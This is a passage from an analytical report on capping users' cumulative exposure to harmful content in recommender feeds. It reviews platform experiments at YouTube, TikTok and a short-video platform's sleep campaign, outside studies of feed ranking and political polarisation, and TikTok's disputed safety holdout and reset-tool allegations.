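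| Method | Watch time | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard constrained learning | +1.7% | +28% |
| Two-stage method | +2.2% | −19% |
| Method that seeks a balance among all responses | −7.4% | −57% |

The same method can therefore limit an unwanted response, such as dislikes, if designers include it. But dislikes are rare and only a partial sign of harm, and the published results of the live test do not include them.

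### YouTube: satisfaction as the goal

YouTube's stated goal is closer to users' interests. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a system that YouTube launched first on its watch page, where suggestions accompany the current video, and then on the home page and in Shorts. It replaced a hand-designed formula. The new system scores each video as

click probability ÷ (click probability + probability of leaving) × lift,

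where "leaving" means abandoning the list of suggestions. The lift is the future satisfaction expected after a click, minus the future satisfaction expected if the user leaves. The subtraction matters because someone who ignores the suggestions may come back through the home page and watch something else.

In one experiment, the team set the value of leaving to zero. Satisfaction from watch-page suggestions rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. The change would have looked like an improvement if the team had measured only the watch page. Tests of a cap face the same risk, since a cap on one page may move the capped videos to another.

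YouTube's system maximises satisfaction subject to minimum levels for secondary objectives, which the paper does not name. At first the engineers combined the objectives with fixed weights, but the balance shifted whenever they added an input or changed the model, and they often had to search for new weights. The later version recalculates the weights as part of training. In a small share of rankings, YouTube moves a randomly chosen candidate to the top. For each secondary objective, the system measures the correlation between the combined scores of these random videos and the rewards they produced. It picks the weights that disturb the primary objective least while keeping every correlation above a set level.

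Before this change, one revision of the model's architecture shifted a secondary objective by 13.15%. Afterwards, the same revision shifted it by 1.46%. This stability would help with a cap on harmful content, because a fixed penalty that works today could fail after the next model update. But YouTube's method only keeps a trade-off steady. If everyone watched twice as many videos of every kind, the correlations would stay the same while exposure doubled, so limiting a user's exposure would still require a running count.

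In live tests that lasted about a week, the first version of the system raised the satisfaction metric by 0.21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. A better model of clicking and leaving added 0.66%. Wu and colleagues define the metric only as long-term cumulative satisfaction with what people watch, and refer to a 2021 Google paper for the details. They report no survey results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube, like Meta, predicts the survey answers of users it has not surveyed, so the metric may well include such predictions. If it does, part of the gain could come from videos whose appeal the prediction model overestimates.

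### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

A ranking system keeps learning after a platform intervenes, which can undo the intervention. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran from April 29 to May 6, 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos, most under 30 seconds, urging viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores for a random 10% of users. It stopped the bonus for each user after one reminder. The other 90% kept the normal ranking.

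The analysis followed 100,000 users from each group. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

| Outcome | Campaign week | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% through week 8 |
| Total app use | +2.18% | About +0.8% to +1.0% in weeks 1 to 6, then no clear difference |

Most of the treatment group never saw a reminder, so the effect on those who did must have been much larger than the group's average. Luo and colleagues estimate that night-time use rose by 93% among users who saw one only because of the bonus. Users who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as expected, and neither did live-stream viewing, which the short-video ranking does not control.

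The proposed explanation is that the campaign forced the system to explore. Before the campaign, the system showed some users few celebrity videos, so it collected little evidence of their interest and kept showing them few. The bonus showed them a celebrity, they responded, and the system's next update took those responses into account. Their feeds then changed well beyond the reminders. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher than in the control group and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. The categories that gained most tended to be those the system had already been showing to celebrity fans.

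Users also became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, whether or not it was related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign of better matching, because an advertising effect should have favoured celebrity-related videos.

This account is plausible but not proven. The researchers could not observe how the model's representation of each user changed. Their theory predicts the strongest effect among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, and the estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. The experiment also had no group whose ranking model stopped updating, so some users may have simply stayed up later during the campaign and kept the habit, with the system adapting to them afterwards. A near-doubling of night-time use after one short video is surprising enough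 to need replication. No one measured sleep or well-being, so it is unclear how much the extra viewing harmed users.

A long-term cap also changes what the system learns. If a weekly cap holds back weight-loss videos, the system learns how the user responds to the replacements, whether those are about football or cosmetic surgery. Luo and colleagues leave open whether a reversal like the one they found also occurs when a platform demotes harmful content instead of promoting something new.

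The choice of what to count matters even more in a system that learns. The campaign would have met a minimum number of sleep reminders even though people stayed up later. With a cap on minutes watched after 1 a.m., a controller would have detected the increase and could have responded by ranking less gripping videos higher at night. The campaign had no such feedback, because the bonus depended only on whether a reminder had appeared.

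The platform could also exclude responses to an intervention from the training data, but the system would still learn from any habits the intervention led users to form. A related problem occurs in experiments where the treatment and control groups share a model, because what the system learns from treated users can affect the control group's rankings. Luo and colleagues think this made their estimates too low.

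### Losses that turn into gains

The effect of a ranking change on engagement can reverse over time. According to a review by Cunningham and colleagues, platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks before launch. Many also measure the effect of their changes with a holdout, a group of users who stay on the old version for perhaps 6 to 12 months. The review collects three cases in which the early and late results were opposite.

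| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks by watch time as well as clicks (2012) | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube lowers the scores of "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout after three months |
| Facebook removes several quality terms from the ranking for one group | Views up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |

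A platform that relied on two-week tests would have rejected YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos and might have extended Facebook's removal of quality terms to everyone. Such tests could also lead a platform to reject a cap on low-quality content, because the losses appear immediately and any benefit comes later. But these are only the few cases that became public, and they may not be representative. They also concern content that eventually drives people away. If harmful content keeps people coming back, a cap will not become profitable even over a longer period.

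Notifications raise a similar problem. Meta (2022) described how Instagram used a model of click probability to decide who should get a daily digest of stories. The digests that went out got more clicks, but many of them went to very active users, who would have seen the same stories anyway. What a notification achieves is

P(visit with it) − P(visit without it).

A notification might raise a daily user's probability of visiting from 94% to 95% and an occasional user's from 10% to 20%. Its effect on the occasional user is ten times as large, although the daily user is far more likely to click. A cap on notifications would therefore lose a platform the fewest visits among its most active users, provided it can tell who would come back unprompted. Instagram's engineers said the main difficulty was that some people are active only because of the notifications.

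Long holdouts can also show how the share of bad content in a feed differs from the total a person sees. In 2016 Twitter began keeping one group of users on a chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that these users viewed about 38% fewer posts per day, but that the share of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher. Together these figures imply that they saw about a third fewer abusive posts in total (0.62 × 1.08 ≈ 0.67), so the chronological feed would do better under a cap on that total. Twitter's ranked feed also included measures against low-quality posts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of engagement ranking.

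### Surveys and return visits in recent tests

Five of the seven platforms at the 2023 workshop used predicted answers to surveys about individual posts, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, describes the use of surveys in recommendation as "far from pervasive". Several workshop participants said at least one of their survey models was correlated with retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention.

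*Retentive Relevance* (2025) introduced a survey measure designed to predict whether a person will return the next day. On a large social platform, small adjustments to ranking scores, based on predicted survey answers, increased engagement and retention and reduced exposure to low-quality content. The preprint described the gains as "substantial". The published version dropped that word, specified that the test lasted 14 days and described the retention outcomes as "short-horizon".

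*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar seven-day test on 5.1% of a short-video platform's main traffic. Satisfied answers and watch time both rose, and dissatisfied answers fell. These results weaken the claim that platforms must choose between engagement and what users say they want. They don't show that the two always align, because the systems were designed to improve both, not to find changes that would please users but reduce watch time.

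Another approach is to detect when people are merely putting up with a video. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) found in surveys that tolerating unwanted recommendations weakened people's loyalty to a platform. The researchers then added signals of tolerance to a video platform's ranking and judged the result by whether users came back the next day.

Pinterest ran a longer test in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group for two months. It aimed to recommend images that people would save and come back to, according to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025). Clicks on previously saved images rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. Saving an image and returning to it is more deliberate than watching the next video, so it is better evidence of lasting interest than watch time. But it is still engagement, and someone with an eating disorder might save and revisit diet images.

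Much of the industry still measures success more simply. *SWIM* (2026) describes a seven-day test on 5% of traffic in Kuaishou's main feed, which has more than 400 million daily users who average over two hours a day in the app. The two core measures were time in the app, which rose 0.351%, and a seven-day measure of retention, which rose 0.048%. The increase in time is about 25 seconds a day for someone who spends two hours in the app, and would total about 2.8 million hours a day across 400 million such users.

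### Selective publication and missing measures

Random assignment and large samples make these experiments strong evidence about what they measure. A platform can detect a change of a few seconds per user per day, which no outside researcher could do with a few thousand volunteers.

However, the public sees only some of the results. Most of the papers come from a platform's own engineers and describe methods that the company later launched. A team that tests many variations and publishes the best will also tend to overstate its gains. If 100 useless changes are each tested with a 95% confidence interval, on average two or three will show a significant improvement by chance. The risk is greatest for small effects, such as the retention gain in *SWIM*, whose interval runs from 0.01% to 0.09%. Unflattering results mostly reach the public in other ways. Much of what Cunningham and colleagues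 report about Facebook comes from leaked internal documents, and university researchers with access to a platform's data conducted the sleep-reminder study.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls for holdouts of at least 12 months and public disclosure of the results. Longer holdouts would help with the problem of short tests, and disclosure with selective publication, but the choice of metric matters as much. *Better Feeds* lists long-term retention among the clear signals of what users value, though in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users may keep returning to a feed that wastes much of their time.

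Platforms sometimes ask users about well-being. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had received a major ranking change with users held out of it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were equal in size, a survey that large would usually detect an average difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. But if a change lowered well-being by 0.2 standard deviations among only the most exposed 5% of users, the average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations, and the survey would miss it about two times in three.

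Caps are meant to help a small group of heavily exposed people, so a platform could identify those people from their viewing before the experiment starts, assign the cap at random among them, and survey them separately. About 400 responses each from the capped and uncapped groups would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

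## Experiments by outside researchers on people's feeds

A cap on exposure helps only if seeing less of something changes how people think, feel or act. Platforms' own tests provide little evidence on this because they mostly measure app use. Outside researchers have tested it by changing what volunteers see and then surveying them. Some pay people to switch between the feeds a platform already offers, and some build new feeds on an open network. Others use a browser extension that reorders posts after the platform sends them and before the user sees them. In one large project, Meta made the changes itself.

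Nearly all of these experiments are about politics. Researchers usually measure affective polarisation, which is hostility towards people who support the other party. They often use a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Removing the ranking

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 US election that gave a random sample of consenting users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. About 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part from October to December, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Meta could reject study designs only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

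Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation* carries the team's press release, which gives figures for the chronological feed on Facebook. Uncivil posts, about 3.2% of the average feed, fell by 43%, while posts from untrustworthy sources, about 2.6% of the feed, rose by 68.8%. People also spent about a fifth less time on the platform. If they viewed proportionally fewer posts, they saw less than half as many uncivil posts in total, but about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources. A chronological feed would therefore have made a cap on uncivil posts easier to meet and a cap on untrustworthy ones harder.

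One reason is that Facebook's ranking did not optimize only for engagement. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* points out that a chronological feed does not penalize hyperactive posters. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the experiment, some of them to limit untrustworthy news after the election, so the control group's feed was ranked more cautiously than usual for part of the experiment.

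After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Two related experiments on Facebook had similar results. In one, people saw fewer posts from sources that shared their politics, with no measurable effect on attitudes. In the other, Meta removed all reshared posts from people's feeds, which cut untrustworthy content by 30.6% but also cut political news by more than half. Polarisation did not change, and people knew less about the news, because more of the reshared news came from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones. A cap on a broad category of content can likewise remove trustworthy posts along with untrustworthy ones.

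Tom Cunningham, in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, calculates that these experiments rule out effects on affective polarisation larger than about 0.03 standard deviations, but not smaller ones. Changing one person's feed for a few weeks does not affect their friends and family or undo years of earlier use, so he thinks the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger than such an experiment would detect. Even so, he doubts that social media caused most of the rise in American polarisation, which began about 20 years before these platforms existed.

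Switching off a ranking algorithm may also fail to undo its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Because 24% of the participants had already been using the chronological feed, the team could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

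| Outcome | Switched on (1,206 people, including controls) | Switched off (3,759 people, including controls) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06, not significant |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02, not significant |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | About 0 | About 0 |

The accounts people followed probably explain much of the asymmetry. The algorithmic feed contained about 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. In a small subsample whose feeds the team recorded, this also changed the chronological feed, which contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts.

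The group that switched off the algorithmic feed was three times as large as the other, so a small sample does not explain the lack of an effect. However, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. A move towards conservative views is also not a harm in itself. The experiment is evidence that opinions changed, but not that X's software changed them in order to raise later engagement, which would be user tampering.

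A cap that counts only recommended posts from accounts the user doesn't follow will miss posts from accounts the user followed because of earlier recommendations. A cap that applies from a user's first week could prevent some of those follows, while one introduced years later would have to offset their effect.

### Changing the signal

A platform could keep ranking posts but use a different measure of what users want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 comparison of Twitter's engagement ranking with two alternatives. The researchers recruited 806 US users and collected the first ten posts from each person's ranked feed, plus the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Each participant then answered questions about all these posts in random order.

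The ranked posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger scores follow a bell curve, the average ranked post was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The ranked posts also expressed more hostility towards the other party (by 0.24 standard deviations), and people felt worse about that party after reading them (by 0.17). Participants valued the ranked posts slightly more overall (by 0.06), but they valued the ranked political posts less (by 0.18). Stanford HAI's finding about feeds that conflict with users' values comes from a later study of X, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026).

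Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten posts each person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from leaving out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers did not feel significantly better about the other party after seeing this feed than after seeing the engagement feed. Ranking posts by what people say they want may therefore leave in the hostility they enjoy.

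A modified version of the feed ranked by readers' stated preferences chose the less hostile post when a reader wanted two posts equally. This greatly reduced hostility without tilting the feed towards the reader's own side. The result suggests that a platform could use stated preferences to choose among posts and a separate rule to limit hostility. However, the researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had selected half of them. Nobody scrolled through the stated-preference feed, and the answers describe people's reactions to single posts, which may not last.

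Researchers ran a longer experiment on the social network Bluesky around the 2024 US presidential election. They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans and randomly gave each one of three feeds for eight weeks (Northwestern University, 2026). One feed ranked posts by engagement and another was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to accounts that engagement ranking tends to over-amplify. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, it did so without judging the content of any post.

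Northwestern IPR's *Detox for Social Media* reports, from an analysis of roughly 20 million posts, that the engagement feed showed more moral outrage and political content. The other two feeds exposed people to less contentious content and still gave them a positive experience. The diversified feed resembles the exposure limits that Morik and colleagues used for groups of items, because it adjusts how much attention each account gets. It could be easier to defend than a cap on hostile posts, since nobody has to decide what counts as hostile, but it would also reduce the exposure of prolific accounts that do no harm.

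### Lowering one class of content

The most direct test of reduced exposure to hostile political posts is a ten-day experiment on X in the summer of 2024. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published a revised version in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties, and posts with at least four counted as hostile.

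The browser extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down one group's feeds. In a parallel experiment, it inserted extra hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study. The researchers removed no posts. Co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University that this was a precaution against possible censorship concerns.

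| Difference from the control group | Fewer hostile posts (727 people, including controls) | More hostile posts (529 people, including controls) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, one day after the study | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger while scrolling, from 0 to 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling, from 0 to 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

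Feelings moved in opposite directions depending on whether exposure was raised or lowered, which is good evidence that the posts caused the change. Participants probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74% noticed no effect on their experience of X. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The differences in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, and nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasts.

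The two treatments had effects of similar size, although one changed exposure four times as much as the other. Chance could explain this, as could the choice of inserted posts, which all took the user's side. Another possible explanation is that the first few hostile posts cause most of the harm. In that case, a cap that removes half of them would achieve much less than half of the benefit. The experiment tested no reduction between zero and 91%.

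Engagement seems to have fallen only slightly. The preprint found no significant differences in time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and gave fewer likes.

### Five rankers over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on a larger scale. In the study, 9,386 people kept an extension on their computers that altered their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds between September 2024 and February 2025. Each person got either the platforms' normal rankings or one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition among researchers. "Bridging" posts are those with qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.

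| Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Raise bridging posts | Not significant |
| Raise bridging posts and lower toxic ones | −0.042 |
| Replace political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Replace political posts with ones that both parties should value | Not significant |
| Add news from reliable and varied sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |
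| All five together | −0.027 |

The combined effect would move a typical person from the middle of the control group to about the 49th percentile. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, roughly as much as American polarisation widens it in two and a half years. Stray and colleagues consider this similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 1.5 degrees includes both greater warmth towards the other party and less warmth towards one's own. The earlier figure counts only warmth towards the other party, so Stray and colleagues found a smaller effect on feelings about opponents.

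The team specified ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one outcome passing the usual significance test. Three did, which is unlikely to be pure luck, and all five rankers shifted polarisation in the same direction. But the rankers had no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy or support for partisan violence. The ten-day experiment published in *Science* had found changes in people's answers to questions placed inside the feed, but this experiment found none, according to *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post on the project's own site.

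People's daily use of the platforms changed by less than half a minute, falling by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit and rising by 0.32 on X. The increase on X suggests that a platform can sometimes improve its feed without reducing the time people spend on it. But the extension measured only computer use, and people may have shifted some of their scrolling to or from their phones.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly because of the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. The ranker that raised bridging posts and lowered toxic ones reduced polarisation without a significant loss in experience, while raising bridging posts alone had no clear effect on polarisation. Holding some posts back may matter more than promoting good ones, but the evidence is weak because the difference between those two rankers was not significant, and adding news worked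 without lowering anything.

### Why the results differ

The experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest. Cunningham's upper limit of 0.03 standard deviations for the effect in the 2020 experiments is consistent with the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found with a different treatment. A true effect of that size could easily be reported as "no effect" in one study and as a success in the other.

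The treatments also changed different things. Removing the ranking changes everything at once, and those changes can offset each other. Facebook's chronological feed, for example, showed less incivility but more untrustworthy news. In the 2020 figures, uncivil posts fell from about 3.2% of the feed to 1.8%, a drop of 1.4 percentage points. Hostile posts on X made up 10.6% of the feed before the ten-day experiment, so a 91% reduction is a drop of nearly 10 points. The two categories overlap only partly, but the X participants saw a far larger change in the content most likely to provoke hostility.

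The effect of changing the signal is less predictable because it depends on what the new signal rewards. Ranking by stated preferences reduced anger but favoured the user's own side, and only two of the five rankers in the long experiment clearly reduced polarisation.

Studies also differ in the outcomes they measure. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithm changed people's opinions about policy and the war in Ukraine but not how they felt about the opposing party. If they had measured only affective polarisation, as many studies do, they would have concluded that the algorithm had no political effect.

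### The nearest thing to a cap

None of these experiments enforced a long-term constraint, because none kept a running total for each user. The reduced-exposure treatment on X comes closest, because it held back one labelled class of posts for a week and left the rest of the ranking in place, much like a very strict cap.

Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, so at 10.6% they would normally have seen about 117 hostile posts a week. The treatment reduced that to about 10. A weekly cap of 10 would have produced a similar average, but it would not have affected someone who views only ten posts a day and so sees about seven hostile ones a week. The extension pushed down hostile posts for light and heavy users alike. A cap of 50 would have cut the average by more than half, but nobody has tested a reduction of that size.

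The news ranker is more like a minimum on exposure than a cap, and its six months of data are an advantage. But the extension limited added news to a share of the feed and did not count what each person had seen over a week.

A browser extension that already classifies every post could enforce a real cap on hostile posts with little extra work, by running a controller for each user. Researchers could then randomly assign different limits and test whether the tenth hostile post of the week does as much damage as the hundredth.

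### Phones, creators and the platform's own learning

Extensions of this kind work only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants who saw a calmer feed on their computers could still see the normal one on their phones, which probably made the measured effects smaller than those of a change on every device. A cap enforced by an extension would also not apply on phones.

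The participants were paid volunteers, and many dropped out. In the six-month experiment, 17,095 people installed the extension, but only 3,739 answered the last survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups, which supports the comparison between groups, but the remaining volunteers may still not be typical users. For the ten-day experiment, the researchers excluded the 26.5% of screened users whose feeds were less than 5% political. This exclusion makes the result less relevant to the average user but more relevant to the heavily exposed people a cap is meant to help. None of the experiments tested repeated weight-loss or sad videos, which platforms might want to cap for individual users.

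Creators had no reason to change what they posted, since altering a few thousand feeds does not change what gets attention on a platform with hundreds of millions of users. Stray and colleagues expect creators to post more constructively if a large platform adopts such a ranking, which would strengthen the effect. Creators might also learn to disguise hostility from the classifier.

The platforms' software kept learning from each participant's clicks, but the volunteers were too few to influence the model that all users share. The experiments therefore could not show whether a limit for everyone would backfire because of what the model learned, as the sleep reminders may have done.

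## TikTok's limit on repeated content, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 TikTok changed its ranking to limit repetition. This is the best-documented case of a large platform limiting cumulative exposure in its live feed. The technique, which TikTok calls dispersion, spaces out similar videos that may be harmful only in quantity. The evidence comes from TikTok's own statements, a sealed internal review that Bloomberg obtained, a lawsuit by New York and an investigation by the European Commission. TikTok disputes both New York's claims and the Commission's.

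### What TikTok has disclosed

TikTok announced in *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021) that it was testing ways to avoid showing people a series of similar videos, "such as around extreme dieting or fitness, sadness, or breakups". It said such content may be fine as a single video but "problematic if viewed in clusters".

The same announcement mentioned two related measures. One was a fixed rule that the feed never shows two videos in a row by the same creator or with the same sound. The other, still in development, was meant to recognise when a narrow type of content, such as videos about loneliness or weight loss, made up most of what someone watched. The second measure is closer to a long-term constraint because it considers a person's viewing over a period, though TikTok did not specify how long.

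In 2025, TikTok published a risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates. Isola (2026) analyses the assessment in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*. TikTok accepts in the assessment that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when every video complies with its rules. It names "dispersion models" as its main remedy but does not state how much repetition they allow, only that the company "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

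The public therefore knows some example categories, but not the window over which repetition is counted, the numerical limit, or how much predicted engagement TikTok will give up to respect it. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether dispersion is a long-term constraint. TikTok's descriptions suggest a spacing rule, which limits how densely similar videos appear but not how many a person sees in total.

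The difference matters most for heavy users. The table compares invented rules for two people whose feeds would otherwise be 73% sad videos. The heavy user watches 7,563 videos in two weeks, a figure from the internal review, and the light user watches 280.

| Invented rule | Heavy user, sad videos in two weeks | Light user, sad videos in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5,521 | 204 |
| Never two in a row | Up to 3,782 | Up to 140 |
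| At most one in any ten | Up to 757 | Up to 28 |
| Cap of 50 per week | 100 | 100 |

Even a limit of one in ten allows the heavy user 54 sad videos a day and the light user two. A spacing rule could still be the better choice if the harm comes from unbroken runs. TikTok's reference to "clusters" suggests the company had runs in mind, but it has published no evidence on whether runs or totals do more damage.

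### The users who did not get the limit

In August 2026 Bloomberg Businessweek reported on a confidential TikTok document from March 2023. The document showed that TikTok had kept about 10% of its US users, roughly 15 million people, on the old version of the ranking for up to a year. Such a group is called a holdout in other platforms' experiments. TikTok wrote the 14-page document only after the magazine had asked about teenagers' safety, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*.

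The purpose was at least partly commercial, because TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed would make people use the app less. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes the document, which describes the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics.

The holdout included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022, within a month of being randomly assigned to it. TikTok's reviewers examined the 7,563 videos the teenager had watched in the two weeks before their death, an average of about 540 a day. They found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but complied with TikTok's rules. Almost 10% broke the rules against normalising suicide or self-harm (Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*).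 The reviewers wrote that the company's protections against such a feed had not applied to this account "by design".

The review is strong evidence of what the old ranking could do, because TikTok's staff wrote it and the findings are unfavourable to the company. It does not establish that the videos caused the death, or that dispersion would have prevented it. The reviewers examined a single account after the death, so their figures do not show what a typical user in the holdout saw. They also did not compare the account with those of similar users who had the new version. *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*, a commentary critical of the company, accepts that those users probably saw depressive videos too.

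The experiment could supply that comparison, but TikTok does not appear to have published the results. In a letter that the U.S. Senate (2026) released on August 19, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked for the complete results, including any differences between the groups, by September 1. Bloomberg Businessweek made the internal review public in August, as the Greek news site Cretalive reported in *Bloomberg* (2026), but the review covers only one account. TikTok's records may therefore already contain the most informative test of an exposure limit, with about 15 million people in one group and 135 million in the other.

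In response to the magazine's report, a TikTok spokesperson expressed sympathy for bereaved families and described the company as "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users". The spokesperson pointed to detection systems and to teams that remove rule-breaking content. This reply does not address most of what the review found, because TikTok allows 73% of the videos and would not have removed them.

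### Whether a holdout can be justified

A platform needs a comparison group to learn what a safeguard does, and even the senators accept in their letter that testing for effectiveness is common practice. TikTok may not have known in late 2021 whether dispersion would work. A poorly designed limit can also do harm, as the sleep reminders on another video platform may have done.

This particular holdout is objectionable because it included minors, apparently without their knowledge, and was meant to measure engagement, among other outcomes. The commentary on the experiment adds that a company giving a change to 90% of its users probably already expects it to be an improvement. That inference is weaker than it looks, because the usual practice of a short test followed by a long holdout would produce the same split.

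The size of the group is harder to defend. The internal review recommended shrinking it to below 1% of users, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out of its 2021 filter bubble* (2026). A rough calculation suggests that TikTok would have lost little information by doing so. Suppose that 60% of its 150 million US users open the app on a given day. With 10% of users held out, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.013 percentage points between the two groups' daily rates. With 1% held out, the typical gap would be about 0.04 points, and TikTok could still reliably detect a change of about 0.1 points.

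A smaller holdout could also have answered the safety question. If one user in a thousand was heavily exposed to sad videos, a 1% holdout would contain about 1,500 of these users. The survey of heavily exposed users suggested earlier needs about 400 responses from each group, so just over a quarter of those in the holdout would have to answer.

Another option is to move people out of the holdout once their exposure passes a threshold. This would protect those at greatest risk, but it would also remove the people whose outcomes matter most from the experiment. Testing a strict limit against a looser one gives everyone some protection, but it cannot measure the effect of having a limit at all.

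### New York's allegations

New York sued TikTok in 2024 over its effects on children. In October 2026 a judge unsealed new allegations about "Algo Refresh", a tool that is supposed to reset a person's recommendations. Novak Jones (2026) reported them in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*. The state alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of users, including teenagers and children, a version that did nothing, and that these users believed they had reset their feeds. According to the complaint, TikTok then compared them with users of the working tool to see how the reset affected time in the app and advertising revenue.

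A dummy version of the reset serves the same scientific purpose as a placebo in a drug trial. People who ask for a reset may already be about to change their habits, so comparing them with everyone else would give a misleading estimate of its effect. But participants in a drug trial know that they may receive a placebo. The complaint quotes a TikTok product manager who objected internally that the feature was about "transparency and control" and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that".

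If the allegation is true, it is in one respect more troubling than the holdout. People in the holdout had not asked for dispersion and probably did not know it existed, whereas people who pressed the reset button had noticed something wrong with their feed. A button that secretly did nothing may have discouraged them from trying something else, such as deleting the app. The state also alleges that the reset had only a temporary effect even when it worked, and that TikTok misled users about this.

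TikTok has broadly denied New York's claims. In a statement, it described testing new products and features as the normal way to "understand how they work in the real world". In a court filing, it confirmed that some tests leave part of its traffic on "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users, as Carville and Mekelburg reported in *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026).

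This dispute is partly about the baseline. People in the holdout were no worse off than if TikTok had never developed dispersion. But if dispersion protects people, they had less protection than the other 90%. TikTok can consistently deny that they were less safe only if it compares them with users before dispersion existed, or concedes that dispersion made little difference to safety.

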